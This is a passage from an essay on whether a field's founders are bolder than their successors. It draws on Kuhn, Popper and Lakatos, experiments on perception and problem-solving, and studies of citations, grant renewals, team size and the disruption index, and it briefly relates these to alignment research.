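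The discovery of nuclear fission supports this argument, but it also shows how training can delay a finding. Researchers who bombarded uranium with neutrons expected to produce other heavy elements, so they chose chemical tests for those. They studied the reaction for almost five years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in 1939 that they could not separate one of the products from barium, a much lighter element. Even then, the two wrote that as chemists they ought to rename the products, but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet contradict all previous experience in nuclear physics. Still, it took trained chemists to establish that the product behaved like barium, and a person with no expectations would not have found that strange.

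When an important anomaly goes unsolved for long enough, the field may enter a crisis. In *The Response to Crisis*, another chapter of the book, Kuhn describes how scientists then propose competing versions of the paradigm, try experiments to see what will happen, and turn to philosophy. So he expected scientists to return to large questions when they could no longer solve the small ones. A mature field's caution would then be temporary, though it could last for generations.

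Kuhn had already defended tradition in "The Essential Tension", a 1959 lecture at a Utah conference on identifying creative scientific talent. According to HPSST, a newsletter on history, philosophy and science teaching, reflection on how people teach science helped shape his theory. Many psychologists and educators of the time took the opposite view of tradition. IAI's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* recounts that in 1950 the psychologist J. P. Guilford thought mass education discouraged creative personalities by stressing conformity. Kuhn agreed that science needs *divergent thinking*, the search for unconventional possibilities. But he argued that it also needs *convergent thinking*, which works within an accepted framework, because usually only people deeply familiar with a tradition find out where it fails. The tension in his title is between these two needs, though he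 added that, strictly speaking, the profession has to meet both and each scientist does not have to. A field can therefore do well with many cautious successors, provided it also keeps some bolder people.

This defence is convincing for physics and chemistry, where theories make exact predictions. It is weaker in fields that have settled on shared methods but lack a theory precise enough to be clearly wrong. Researchers in such fields can solve puzzles for years without meeting an anomaly that forces them to reconsider, so it matters whether a young field such as alignment research has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

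### Objections from Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted that normal science exists but thought it dangerous. In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he wrote that the normal scientist "has been badly taught", having learned a technique without asking why it works. He thought universities should instead train people to criticize. He recalled that in about 1933 a friend had complained about engineering students who only wanted to "know the facts" and felt uneasy with any theory that was not generally accepted. Popper feared that this attitude would become normal among scientists.

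Popper also disputed the history, arguing that at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity and that their supporters had learned from arguing with one another. This is a good objection to the idea that every mature science has one ruling paradigm, but it doesn't show that most scientists spent their time on such arguments.

Popper conceded that science needs some dogmatism, because scientists who yield to criticism too easily never discover how strong their theories are. This brings him fairly close to Kuhn, but they still disagreed about how easily scientists can leave a framework they have learned. Popper thought that "if we try, we can break out of our framework at any time". Kuhn replied in the same volume that if scientists need a framework to do research, they can hardly be free to drop it whenever they like. He also argued that a science advances faster when its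 members stop arguing about fundamentals and save those arguments for a crisis.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further than Popper and wanted scientists to develop many rival theories at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* reports that Kuhn considered this destructive to modern science, and impractical because a successful framework is so hard to build.

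Imre Lakatos, one of the collection's editors, proposed a compromise. He described science as a competition between *research programmes*. Members of a programme agree not to give up a "hard core" of assumptions, so when a prediction fails, they change other assumptions instead. They also have a plan for which problems to tackle next. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failed predictions. Lakatos regarded Kuhn's normal science as a programme that had gained a monopoly, which he thought rare and undesirable.

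On this view, a successor may still spend a career on small problems, but can ask whether the programme is progressing and may have a rival programme to join. Small problems therefore do the most harm when a degenerating programme has no rivals. It is hard to know when to leave, and Lakatos set no deadline because a programme that is doing badly can recover.

### Kuhn on the young and the new

Kuhn thought those who invent a new paradigm are almost always "either very young or very new to the field". They have spent less time following the old rules, so they notice more easily that the rules have stopped working. This complicates the idea of bold founders and timid successors, because anyone who overthrows a mature field's paradigm must have entered the field after its founders.

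A difference between two kinds of late entrant may explain this. People who learn a field from its textbooks and stay in it have the training that Kuhn described, while those who arrive from other fields have been trained to solve different puzzles. The physicists who joined the phage group came from another field, and in that respect Kuhn's revolutionaries resemble founders. Very young scientists are harder to explain, since they have usually just finished their training. Kuhn's explanation must be that people become committed to the rules through years of research, not through exercises alone. Part of the effect of training would then be an age effect that grows over a career.

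The remark is also about the few people who invent paradigms, not the average newcomer. If 80 per cent of a growing field's members arrived in the past ten years, and everyone is equally likely to have a revolutionary idea, these recent arrivals will have 80 per cent of such ideas. Most revolutionaries could be new even if most newcomers were more cautious than their elders. Kuhn admitted in a footnote that the generalization was a cliché that "badly needs systematic investigation", and researchers have since measured how age and time of entry affect scientists' work.

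### Lost ability or lost habit

Training on puzzles might make scientists less able to see other kinds of problem, or it might only get them out of the habit of looking. A grant for unusual questions or a colleague from another field might be enough to restore the habit. A loss of ability would be more serious, and the field might need to recruit people with different training. Popper's claim that we can break out of a framework if we try implies that scientists have only lost the habit. Kuhn was closer to the view that training reduces their ability. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a later chapter of his book, he argues that training helps determine the world a scientist sees, and that scientists must re-educate their perception after a revolution.

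Kuhn's experimental evidence came from a 1949 study in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards one at a time, at first briefly and then for longer and longer. Some cards were wrong, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. At first people nearly always identified these as ordinary cards, without hesitation. With longer exposures they became uneasy, and eventually most of them saw what was wrong. After two or three such cards they had little trouble with the rest. But a few people never adjusted. Even at forty times the average exposure needed for normal cards, they misidentified more than 10 per cent of the wrong ones, and one of them was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

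Most people, then, missed the anomaly because of their expectations only until they learned that anomalies were possible, which looks more like a habit than a lost ability. The few who never adjusted are closer to what Kuhn had in mind. But the result may not apply to choosing a research problem, which can take months rather than the moments needed to recognize a card. The experiment also didn't include people unfamiliar with cards, who presumably would have found nothing odd about a red six of spades.

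Experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942 did compare people with and without practice. The task was to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, one can get 100 units by filling B and pouring off A once and C twice:

127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100

After several problems with this solution, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The same method works, but it is easier to fill A and pour off C, since 23 − 3 = 20. Most people who had practised used the long method, while those who had not nearly always found the short one. Many of the practised group also failed on a problem that only the short method could solve, though a warning not to be blind helped some of them. They could still subtract after a few minutes of practice. Years of scientific training might have a deeper effect,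 but they also teach many methods instead of one.

Historical cases suggest that trained scientists can change their minds. In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin points out that many physicists were working during the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's and could later explain why they accepted it. However, accepting someone else's new idea is easier than coming up with one.

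Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, describes a dispute in which established scientists produced the new idea themselves. In the 1830s the geologist Henry De la Beche reported finding fossils typical of the coal-bearing rocks in strata thought to be far older. This threatened the accepted practice of matching rocks in different regions by their fossils. About a dozen leading geologists argued over it for some eight years and repeatedly changed their positions. All but a couple finally agreed that there had been a separate Devonian period in the earth's history, a solution neither side had foreseen. Rudwick concludes that normal science is often more inventive than Kuhn allowed. But geology was still quite new, and most of these men had probably learned it in the field, so the case is a weak test of what textbook training does.

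The evidence slightly favours a lost habit over a lost ability. None of it compares the same people's choice of problems before and after they trained, which a proper test would require.

Published work may also be a poor guide to what trained scientists can see. The historian L. Pearce Williams, another contributor to Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, complained that neither Kuhn nor Popper had hard evidence of what most scientists do. His example was Michael Faraday, whose papers on electricity from the 1830s look like perfect puzzle-solving, each step following from the last. But Faraday's diary, notes and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821.

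## How careers reward and select for safe problems

Scientists who can see a large question may still have good reasons not to work on it. Their jobs and grants depend mainly on finished work, and a large question may yield nothing to publish for years. This can shift a field toward safe problems in two ways. *Rewards* change what people choose, as when a biologist who wants a permanent post shelves an ambitious project. *Selection* changes who remains, as when a biologist who keeps working on such a project doesn't get the post and leaves research. Selection can shift the field even if no one changes their mind.

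A secure post might encourage bolder science by allowing scientists who chose safe problems only for the rewards to return to the large question, but it does nothing for those who have already left.

### What citations reward

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often researchers in biomedical chemistry try something new. They used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, each tagged by the library's indexers with at least two chemicals. They linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links.

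They then sorted the links in each year's articles into five strategies. A *jump* brings in a chemical that was not yet in the network. The other four strategies depend on clusters, which are groups of chemicals that often appear together, much like subfields. A *new consolidation* links two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time. For example, a 2007 article showed that a small protein fragment called NAP protects nerve cells against kainic acid, a poison. A *new bridge* makes the first link between chemicals from different clusters. *Repeat consolidations* and *repeat bridges* return to links already published.

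From 1983 to 2008, repeats made up 85.8 per cent of the links. The other 14.2 per cent were new consolidations and bridges (12.4 per cent) and jumps (1.8 per cent). Scientists probably attempt new links more often than this, because a failed project usually leaves no article to count.

The rarer strategies earned more citations on average, but the number also varied more from article to article. To find out whether the extra citations made up for the risk, Foster and colleagues sorted whole articles into three groups. Articles with only known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with at least one new link but no new chemical received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. A project's expected citations are its chance of success multiplied by the average for its group. A scientist who cares only about citations should therefore be indifferent between the strategies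 when:

*p*(new) × 11.00 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38, so *p*(new) = 0.76 × *p*(repeat)

*p*(jump) × 12.90 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38, so *p*(jump) = 0.65 × *p*(repeat)

If 80 per cent of repeat projects succeed, for example, about 61 per cent of new-link projects and 52 per cent of jumps would have to succeed to break even. Foster and colleagues doubted that novel projects succeed that often, and concluded that repeating is probably the best strategy for anyone who wants citations.

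The conclusion depends on a guess about failure rates, which nobody can observe in a database of published articles. The guess may be too high, since a scientist who looks for a new link and doesn't find it can often publish something about known ones from the same experiments. But the averages may also overstate the benefit of novelty. If abler or better-funded scientists try new links more often, some of the extra citations are due to their ability or funding rather than the strategy.

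If repeating is the better strategy for gaining citations, scientists take more risks than a concern for citations alone would explain. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists occasionally gamble in the hope of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had used new links and new chemicals more than other authors. But prizes go to people whose gambles succeeded, and the paper does not establish whether the winners take more risks, have better foresight or are just luckier.

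### A stable mix of strategies

The mix of strategies hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, even though untried links between known chemicals outnumbered known links by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues therefore think scientists became more conservative relative to their opportunities. Their model could reproduce the actual mix only if its imaginary scientist's preference for known links grew stronger over time.

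Part of this growth in opportunity is arithmetic. *n* chemicals form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of chemicals roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most of those pairs are presumably uninteresting. Foster and colleagues accept that scientists may be able to dismiss the overwhelming majority without an experiment, but still think scientists neglect many good ones.

The same stability counts somewhat against the claim that successors are more cautious than founders. If each entry cohort had been more cautious than the one before, the share of new links should have fallen over 25 years as older researchers retired, unless something else, such as better instruments, offset the decline by pushing everyone toward new links at about the same rate. The share did not fall. However, the data do not cover the change from founders to successors, because biomedical chemistry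 was already mature in 1983.

### Succession and subversion

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu suggested why newcomers in particular might play safe. They can follow a *succession* strategy, in which they accept the field's current standards, make modest contributions and expect to inherit their elders' positions in time. They can instead follow a *subversion* strategy and try to change the standards, but this is much riskier because the people who judge their work got their positions under the old ones. In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu describes scientific strategies as both social and intellectual, and holds that scientists' choices depend partly on the social capital that comes with their position. Newcomers have little of this capital to lose, but they also have little to fall back on if a risky choice fails.

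Foster and colleagues (2015) framed the published version of their study with Bourdieu's theory, treating repeated links as succession and new links as subversion. The match is loose because a chemist who reports the first link between two well-known compounds may be doing just what the field's senior members want, without challenging anyone's standards. The 14.2 per cent is therefore better read as a measure of novelty than of subversion.

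Bourdieu's distinction also suggests a difference between founders and successors that doesn't depend on courage. Succession requires a position to inherit, so a field without chairs, journals or prizes gives cautious people little reason to enter. Once the field has these, it attracts cautious people too.

### A filter that changes nobody's mind

The effect of selection is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose 1,000 people enter a field. Half always take safe projects and pass each career review with probability 0.8, while the other half always take risky projects and pass with probability 0.3. Anyone who fails a review leaves. After one review, 400 safe and 150 risky researchers remain. After three, the numbers are:

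safe: 500 × 0.8³ = 256

risky: 500 × 0.3³ = 13.5

About 95 per cent of the survivors are now the safe type, though none of them has changed how they work since the first day. A visitor who interviewed them might wrongly conclude that the field had taught them to be cautious.

The result depends heavily on how often reviews take place and how much failure they allow. The table compares some review rules over the same nine years, keeping the two pass rates fixed.

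| Rule | Safe survivors | Risky survivors | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviews, no failure allowed | 131 | Fewer than 1 | 99.7% |
| Three reviews, no failure allowed | 256 | 14 | 95% |
| One review, of the latest project only | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| Three reviews, one failure allowed | 448 | 108 | 81% |
| Three reviews, two failures allowed | 496 | 329 | 60% |

Allowing one failure multiplies the number of risky survivors by eight. Frequent reviews would probably do more harm in practice than the table shows, because risky projects often take longer and would have fewer results after 18 months than after three years.

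A pass-or-fail review removes risk-takers at the same rate however much their successes are worth. If a risky success is worth three times as much to science as a safe one, a risky project is worth 0.9 units on average and a safe one 0.8, so the field would do better with more risk-takers.

This filter does not by itself make later cohorts more cautious. If every cohort starts out half safe and half risky, veterans will always be more cautious than newcomers, but the newcomers of 1990 will be as bold as those of 1960. In a survey this would look like an age effect, even though no individual changes with age. A difference between cohorts requires something else, such as reviews that get stricter over time or survivors who pass on their style. If each survivor trains the same number of students to work as they do, the next cohort starts out 95 per cent safe and is 99.7 per cent safe after its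 own three reviews. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has offered a selection-based account of his field.

### When bold laboratories leave more students

Unlike the invented example, O'Connor's (2019) simulation in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* gives more credit for a brilliant success than for an adequate one. It has 100 laboratories, about half of them conservative. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns one unit of credit for each success. Each risk-taking laboratory has its own success rate, which is always lower and often zero, but it earns from 2 to 20 units for each success, depending on the run. In every round an old laboratory closes, and the laboratory with the most credit in a random sample founds a new one of its own type.

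This process favoured risk-takers. In one set of runs, where a risky success earned 10 units, the two types won equally often, although a risk-taking laboratory could expect only about 0.5 units per round and a conservative one 0.8. Only the most successful laboratories founded new ones, and risk-takers made up most of both the very top and the very bottom. Larger samples, which represent fiercer competition, helped risk-takers further. Competition might therefore make each scientist more cautious while the students of a few bold ones come to dominate the field.

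The advantage of risky science shrank when students could not repeat their teachers' success. A student of someone who studies salamander ecology can study it too, but O'Connor doubts that a student of Einstein could do what Einstein did. When students of risk-takers were assigned a new success rate at random, while students of conservative laboratories inherited their teachers' rate, conservative science tended to win unless the rewards for risky success were very large.

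O'Connor uses the model to show what is possible, and notes that it leaves out young researchers' need to publish quickly to get a job. That need drives the hypothetical filter above. Whether selection favors risky or safe problems thus depends on whether a career works more like a contest, where only the best results count, or like an exam, where one has to avoid failing. Hiring for a famous department resembles a contest, while renewing a grant is closer to an exam.

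### How strong the filter is

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund most independent biomedical laboratories through a standard grant called the R01, which a scientist must renew every few years. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 R01 funding periods from 1980 to 2015, of which 45.2 per cent led to a renewal. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth, allowing for differences in the scientists' age, record and institution.

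| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest |
|---|---|
| Gap between the grant's most and least cited articles | 9.5 points lower |
| Later work cites the grant's articles but not their sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Departure from the scientist's own earlier topics | 6.9 points lower |
| Departure from what other funded scientists study | 4.0 points lower |

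The penalty is real but much smaller than the 50-point gap in the invented example. If safe projects had a 50 per cent chance of renewal and risky ones 40 per cent, 66 per cent of the field's projects would be safe after three renewals, compared with 95 per cent in that example. Losing one grant need not end a career, since about 60 per cent of the articles these scientists published during the grant did not acknowledge it.

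The true penalty may be larger, because Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only projects that had already won a first grant. They also inferred risk from published results and do not claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. On most measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academies. It stayed fairly stable over the 35 years, so it gives little reason to expect recent cohorts to be more cautious than those of the 1980s.

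Grants whose articles combined topics that had only recently appeared together in the literature were more likely to win renewal, so reviewers did not object to novelty itself. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the proposal that bacteria cause stomach ulcers as a novel idea with modest technical risk. It contradicted decades of medical opinion, but a fairly simple experiment could test it. A field can therefore keep producing many new combinations, like the new chemical links in Foster and colleagues' data, while its members avoid projects that might fail.

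Many risky projects deserve to fail, so reviewers may be right to turn some down. But later patents generally cited articles from renewed risky grants more than articles from safer grants. This suggests that reviewers held the risky grants to a higher standard, although the pattern reversed on one of the four measures after an adjustment for earlier output.

Part of the bias towards safe problems may come from the timing of review. In work described in FQxI's *Risky Business*, the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom argue that funders who judge research before it is done will prefer projects that are likely to succeed. Bergstrom also notes that researchers blame funders for the lack of risky research, while funders reply that researchers don't propose any. Both can be right, since scientists who expect a risky proposal to be rejected will not write it, and incentives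 then steer them away from risky work before funders select among proposals.

### Leaving and changing course

Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, found signs of both mechanisms in the careers of 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They studied interdisciplinary work, measured by the share of an article's references outside its main discipline. Such work puts a young scientist between departments that hire and promote by discipline, though it is not the same as risky work.

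Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 per cent of researchers had stopped publishing by about the eighth year of their careers. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. Poor articles do not seem to explain the difference, since interdisciplinary articles were less likely to end up with few citations. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped publishing earlier than the moderate group.

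Among the researchers who stayed, those who began above the median for interdisciplinarity became less interdisciplinary, especially in the first few years after graduation, when most departures also occur. Departures alone cannot explain this, because the pattern held when Berkes and colleagues followed the same individuals over time. Those who began below the median shifted the other way by a larger amount, so on average biomedical scientists became more interdisciplinary with experience. This is the opposite of what we would expect if scientists simply grew more cautious with age.

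Students tended to resemble their advisers, even in articles the students wrote without them. If advisers pass on their habits in this way, the loss of individual scientists could lead to a difference between cohorts. But the resemblance may also arise because students choose their advisers, and Berkes and colleagues warn against reading it as cause and effect.

### Funding that tolerates failure

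In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway and had strong evidence that it worked within four years. The next review began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for the method. We hear less often about scientists who ignored similar advice and lost their laboratories, so his success doesn't show how often such risks pay off.

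*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more forgiving funding terms lead scientists to take more risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appoints biologists for about five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds people instead of projects, so they can drop an idea that isn't working. Those who lose their appointment get two more years of support. A typical R01 grant at the time lasted three years and paid for a project with specified results. The institute's first review was also lenient in practice. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments, compared with 28.3 per cent at the second, and a scientist's recent record predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first.

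The study began with 73 scientists whom the institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to rely on grants from the NIH and others. Azoulay and colleagues dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists before the appointment, and compared how the two groups' output changed afterwards.

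By this comparison, the appointment raised a scientist's output of articles by 39 per cent. The number of their articles among the most cited 5 per cent rose by 55 per cent, and the number in the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. Hughes scientists also changed direction more, as the keywords on their later articles overlapped about 10 per cent less with those on their earlier ones, and their topics were newer. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointment, so a review at three years would have shown no benefit.

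Hughes scientists also published 35 per cent more "flops", articles that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, because a programme that only picked talented people should not produce more failures. But the scientists published about 39 per cent more articles in total, so flops may not have become a larger share of their work. The change in topics is better evidence, because it does not depend on how much they published.

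Other explanations are possible. The institute's judges may have recognized scientists who were about to branch out anyway. The institute also gave them more money, and they did not publish more articles per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues think the terms of funding were the main cause, but they could not fully separate the effect of the terms from that of the money. They also studied only people who had already done very well, so their results don't show whether lenient terms would make an average beginner bolder or just less productive.

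Even so, this is the most direct evidence that rewards affect intellectual style. These biologists had all been through conventional training and several rounds of selection, yet many still took up new questions when their funding allowed it. That supports the idea that trained scientists keep the ability to look for such questions but lose the habit.

The original 73 Hughes scientists also trained 83 future winners of the same early-career prizes, an average of more than one each, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that adventurous students may have sought out the Hughes laboratories. Whatever the reason, successful students can come out of bold laboratories, and in O'Connor's model this lets risky science spread.

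James Evans, one of Foster's co-authors, draws a similar lesson about funding in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*. He recommends either rewarding whole groups, as the telephone company's research centre, Bell Labs, once did, or funding individuals independently of their projects. Either would let a scientist's failures be judged as part of a larger body of work, much like the rules in the table that allow a failure or two.

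### Why founders may escape

A new field has no panel of specialists to reject its founders for doing the work badly, but founders still need an income. Some, like Charles Darwin, have had private money. Others hold a post in an older discipline, which they may have won with conventional work, and those with high status can survive a failed venture. The smaller penalty for academy members at the NIH fits this explanation. If it is correct, founders were bold partly because nobody was reviewing them, and many of their successors would have been equally bold in their place.

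But founders may instead have faced stronger selection than anyone else. They usually work between existing disciplines, and in Berkes and colleagues' data the people who worked between disciplines most were among the first to stop publishing. Most of the earliest phage researchers also left the group, though some went on to other science. The founders we know about might therefore be the few whose risky choices succeeded.

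These explanations could be tested against a full list of a field's early members, including those who never became well known. If founders escaped review, most early members should have had secure posts or other means of support when they joined, and few should have left research. If founders were lucky survivors, the list should include many people without such posts whose careers ended soon after they joined.

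It is hard for founders to pass on their freedom from review to their students. When founders create posts, they also need a way to choose among the applicants, and their students are the first people in the field whose careers depend on that choice.

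## How a field's age changes the problems that are left

Besides escaping review, founders get first choice of the problems. If this is why their work looks bolder, the same people would have done less ambitious work if they had entered the field later. For example, a young Delbrück who joined the phage group in 1965 would have been mapping the genes of T4 like the rest of the group.

In the simplest version of this explanation, founders take the problems that are both important and fairly easy, and leave the rest. But a field's age could matter even if good problems never ran out. Newcomers to an old field have more to learn before they can contribute, and readers have more papers to choose from. Most of the evidence comes from citations, and early papers tend to be cited more regardless of their content.

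### More to learn before starting

Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones pointed out that newcomers have to climb up first, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. He called this the *burden of knowledge*. Newcomers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower subject and relying on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

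Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories Jones examined. Jones looked up inventors' ages by matching their names and postcodes to a public website of birth dates, which worked for 56,281 of 224,152 people. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch technological fields from one patent to the next, which Jones took as a sign of narrower expertise.

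These trends could reflect anything that changed between 1975 and 1999, so Jones also compared fields within the same period. For each patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on, as a rough measure of how much knowledge it built on. In fields where patents built on more knowledge, inventors worked in larger teams and specialized more, but they did not start inventing any later. Jones argues that people avoid a field that demands extra years of study unless it also pays better, so training times even out across fields, and people in the more demanding ones cope by learning a smaller part of the subject.

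A founder who arrived late would have to specialize too, which suggests that the field has changed rather than the people. But the effect of specializing may last. People who learned the whole field while it was small can keep up as it grows, but those who start with one corner of a large field may never get an overview of the rest. In that case the field's stage produces a true cohort effect, because it determines how much of the field each cohort has time to learn.

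Specialists with narrow expertise can still take on large questions by working in teams, which can attempt what no member could do alone. But narrow expertise probably makes it harder for one person to decide that a whole field is asking the wrong question. Jones's data come from patents, and people who write scientific papers may respond differently.

### The advantage of coming first

Researchers often find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper that already has many citations tends to gain more, which gives the first papers in a field a head start. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008), the physicist Mark Newman compared this theory with citation records. In some areas the effect was so strong that writing the first paper was a better way to get citations than writing the best one. Other areas had no such effect, perhaps because they were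 not self-contained fields. A few later papers received far more citations than the theory predicted, and Newman suggested looking for breakthroughs among them.

Research on scale-free networks, in which a few points have a very large share of the links, suggests how large the advantage can be. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) compared the paper that started this research, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, with 692 later papers that had "scale-free networks" in their titles. The first paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the others would suggest. A simple model in which citations attract citations predicts a factor of about 9.5. The first paper's content may still have mattered, because it contained the idea that all the others used.

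Comparing papers on similar subjects partly deals with this problem. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) paired similar physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and found that the earlier paper in a pair tended to have more citations. Anyone who uses citations to judge the importance of a scientist's questions will probably overrate founders, even if their successors write equally good papers.

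### An index of disruption

Citation counts also fail to distinguish a paper that opens a new direction from one that improves an existing method. Many researchers therefore use the *disruption index*, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It depends on whether later papers cite a work instead of, or together with, the earlier research it built on:

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

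*F* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. Researchers usually count papers from the first five years after publication.

Suppose that six later papers cite only the work, two cite both, and two cite only its references. Then:

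*D* = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4

The score would be 1 if all ten papers cited the work and ignored its references, and −1 if all ten cited both.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) gives James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a disruptiveness score of 0.62. Their model replaced earlier ones, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, so later authors had little reason to cite those. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it applied an existing theorem that people went on citing. Both papers contributed to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

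Founders have an advantage on this measure too. The first paper in a field has few close predecessors, so later authors have little reason to cite its references, and its score tends to be high. The score may fairly describe the paper's place in history, but it is weak evidence of whether its author was bolder than the people who came later.

### Crowded fields

The sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans think a field can slow down simply because it publishes too much. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), they argue that readers and reviewers with too many papers to read judge a new one by how it relates to papers they already know. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of those papers. When many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention, and none may reach the whole field.

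Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The table below shows their estimates for fields of different sizes. The last column multiplies each field's size by the share in the column before it.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share with *D* above zero | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
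| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The largest fields still publish the greatest number of highly disruptive papers, but these make up a much smaller share of their output. The most cited papers also become harder to displace as a field grows. The year-to-year correlation in the ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers is 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1 per cent of papers rose from 8.6 to 16.7 per cent.

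Crowding could make scientists cautious even if plenty of large questions remain, because they may not pursue a strange idea if they expect it to go unread. But the same figures could arise if scientists are as bold as ever and readers no longer notice their strange ideas. An index based on later citations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Large fields also tend to be old, so Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate the effect of size from that of age. A tenfold increase in papers per year raised the correlation in the top-50 ranking by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging did. If that is right, a small field should stay open to new ideas longer than a large field of the same age.

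### The life of a field on arXiv

In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) used 1.5 million papers from arXiv to follow fields from beginning to end. arXiv is a repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers and tag them by field. Out of 175 fields, they kept the 72 that had at least ten years of activity and a single clear peak. In 66 of these, the field's share of all arXiv papers followed a curve that rises fairly quickly and falls more slowly.

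Some fields rise and fall much faster than others, so they converted calendar time into a common scale:

*t*′ = (*t* − *α*) / *β*

Here *t* is the time since the field's first paper, *α* is the time at which the field peaked, and *β* measures how spread out its rise and fall were. They could then divide every field's life into the same five stages, from creation to late decay.

Papers from the creation stage had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in late decay. The early authors had also published in more fields over their careers, 16.9 compared with 7.9. The disruption index was highest at creation and fell steadily afterwards. We would expect this pattern if new fields attract people from elsewhere who ask open questions, and specialists later fill in the details.

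Much of the pattern may come from arXiv itself, which only opened in 1991. Combinatorics and materials science, two of the largest fields in the study, are far older, so their "creation" is often just when people began posting papers there. Singh and colleagues also counted only citations between arXiv papers. An early arXiv paper had few others to cite, which tends to raise its disruption score for the reasons above.

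The finding that early authors were near the start of their careers has a similar weakness, because the study dates each career from the author's first arXiv paper. A professor who first posted there in 1992, after thirty years of research, would look like a beginner. The study is better evidence that teams grow and authors specialize than that founders are young or unusually disruptive. Even the growth of teams may partly reflect a trend across science.

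### The dispute over a general decline

In the most famous use of the disruption index, Park and colleagues studied science as a whole, calculating the index for 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences, with the steepest falls in the early decades. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same, but their share fell as the total grew. The common verbs in titles also changed, from words such as "produce" and "determine" in 1950 to "improve" and "enhance" in 2010.

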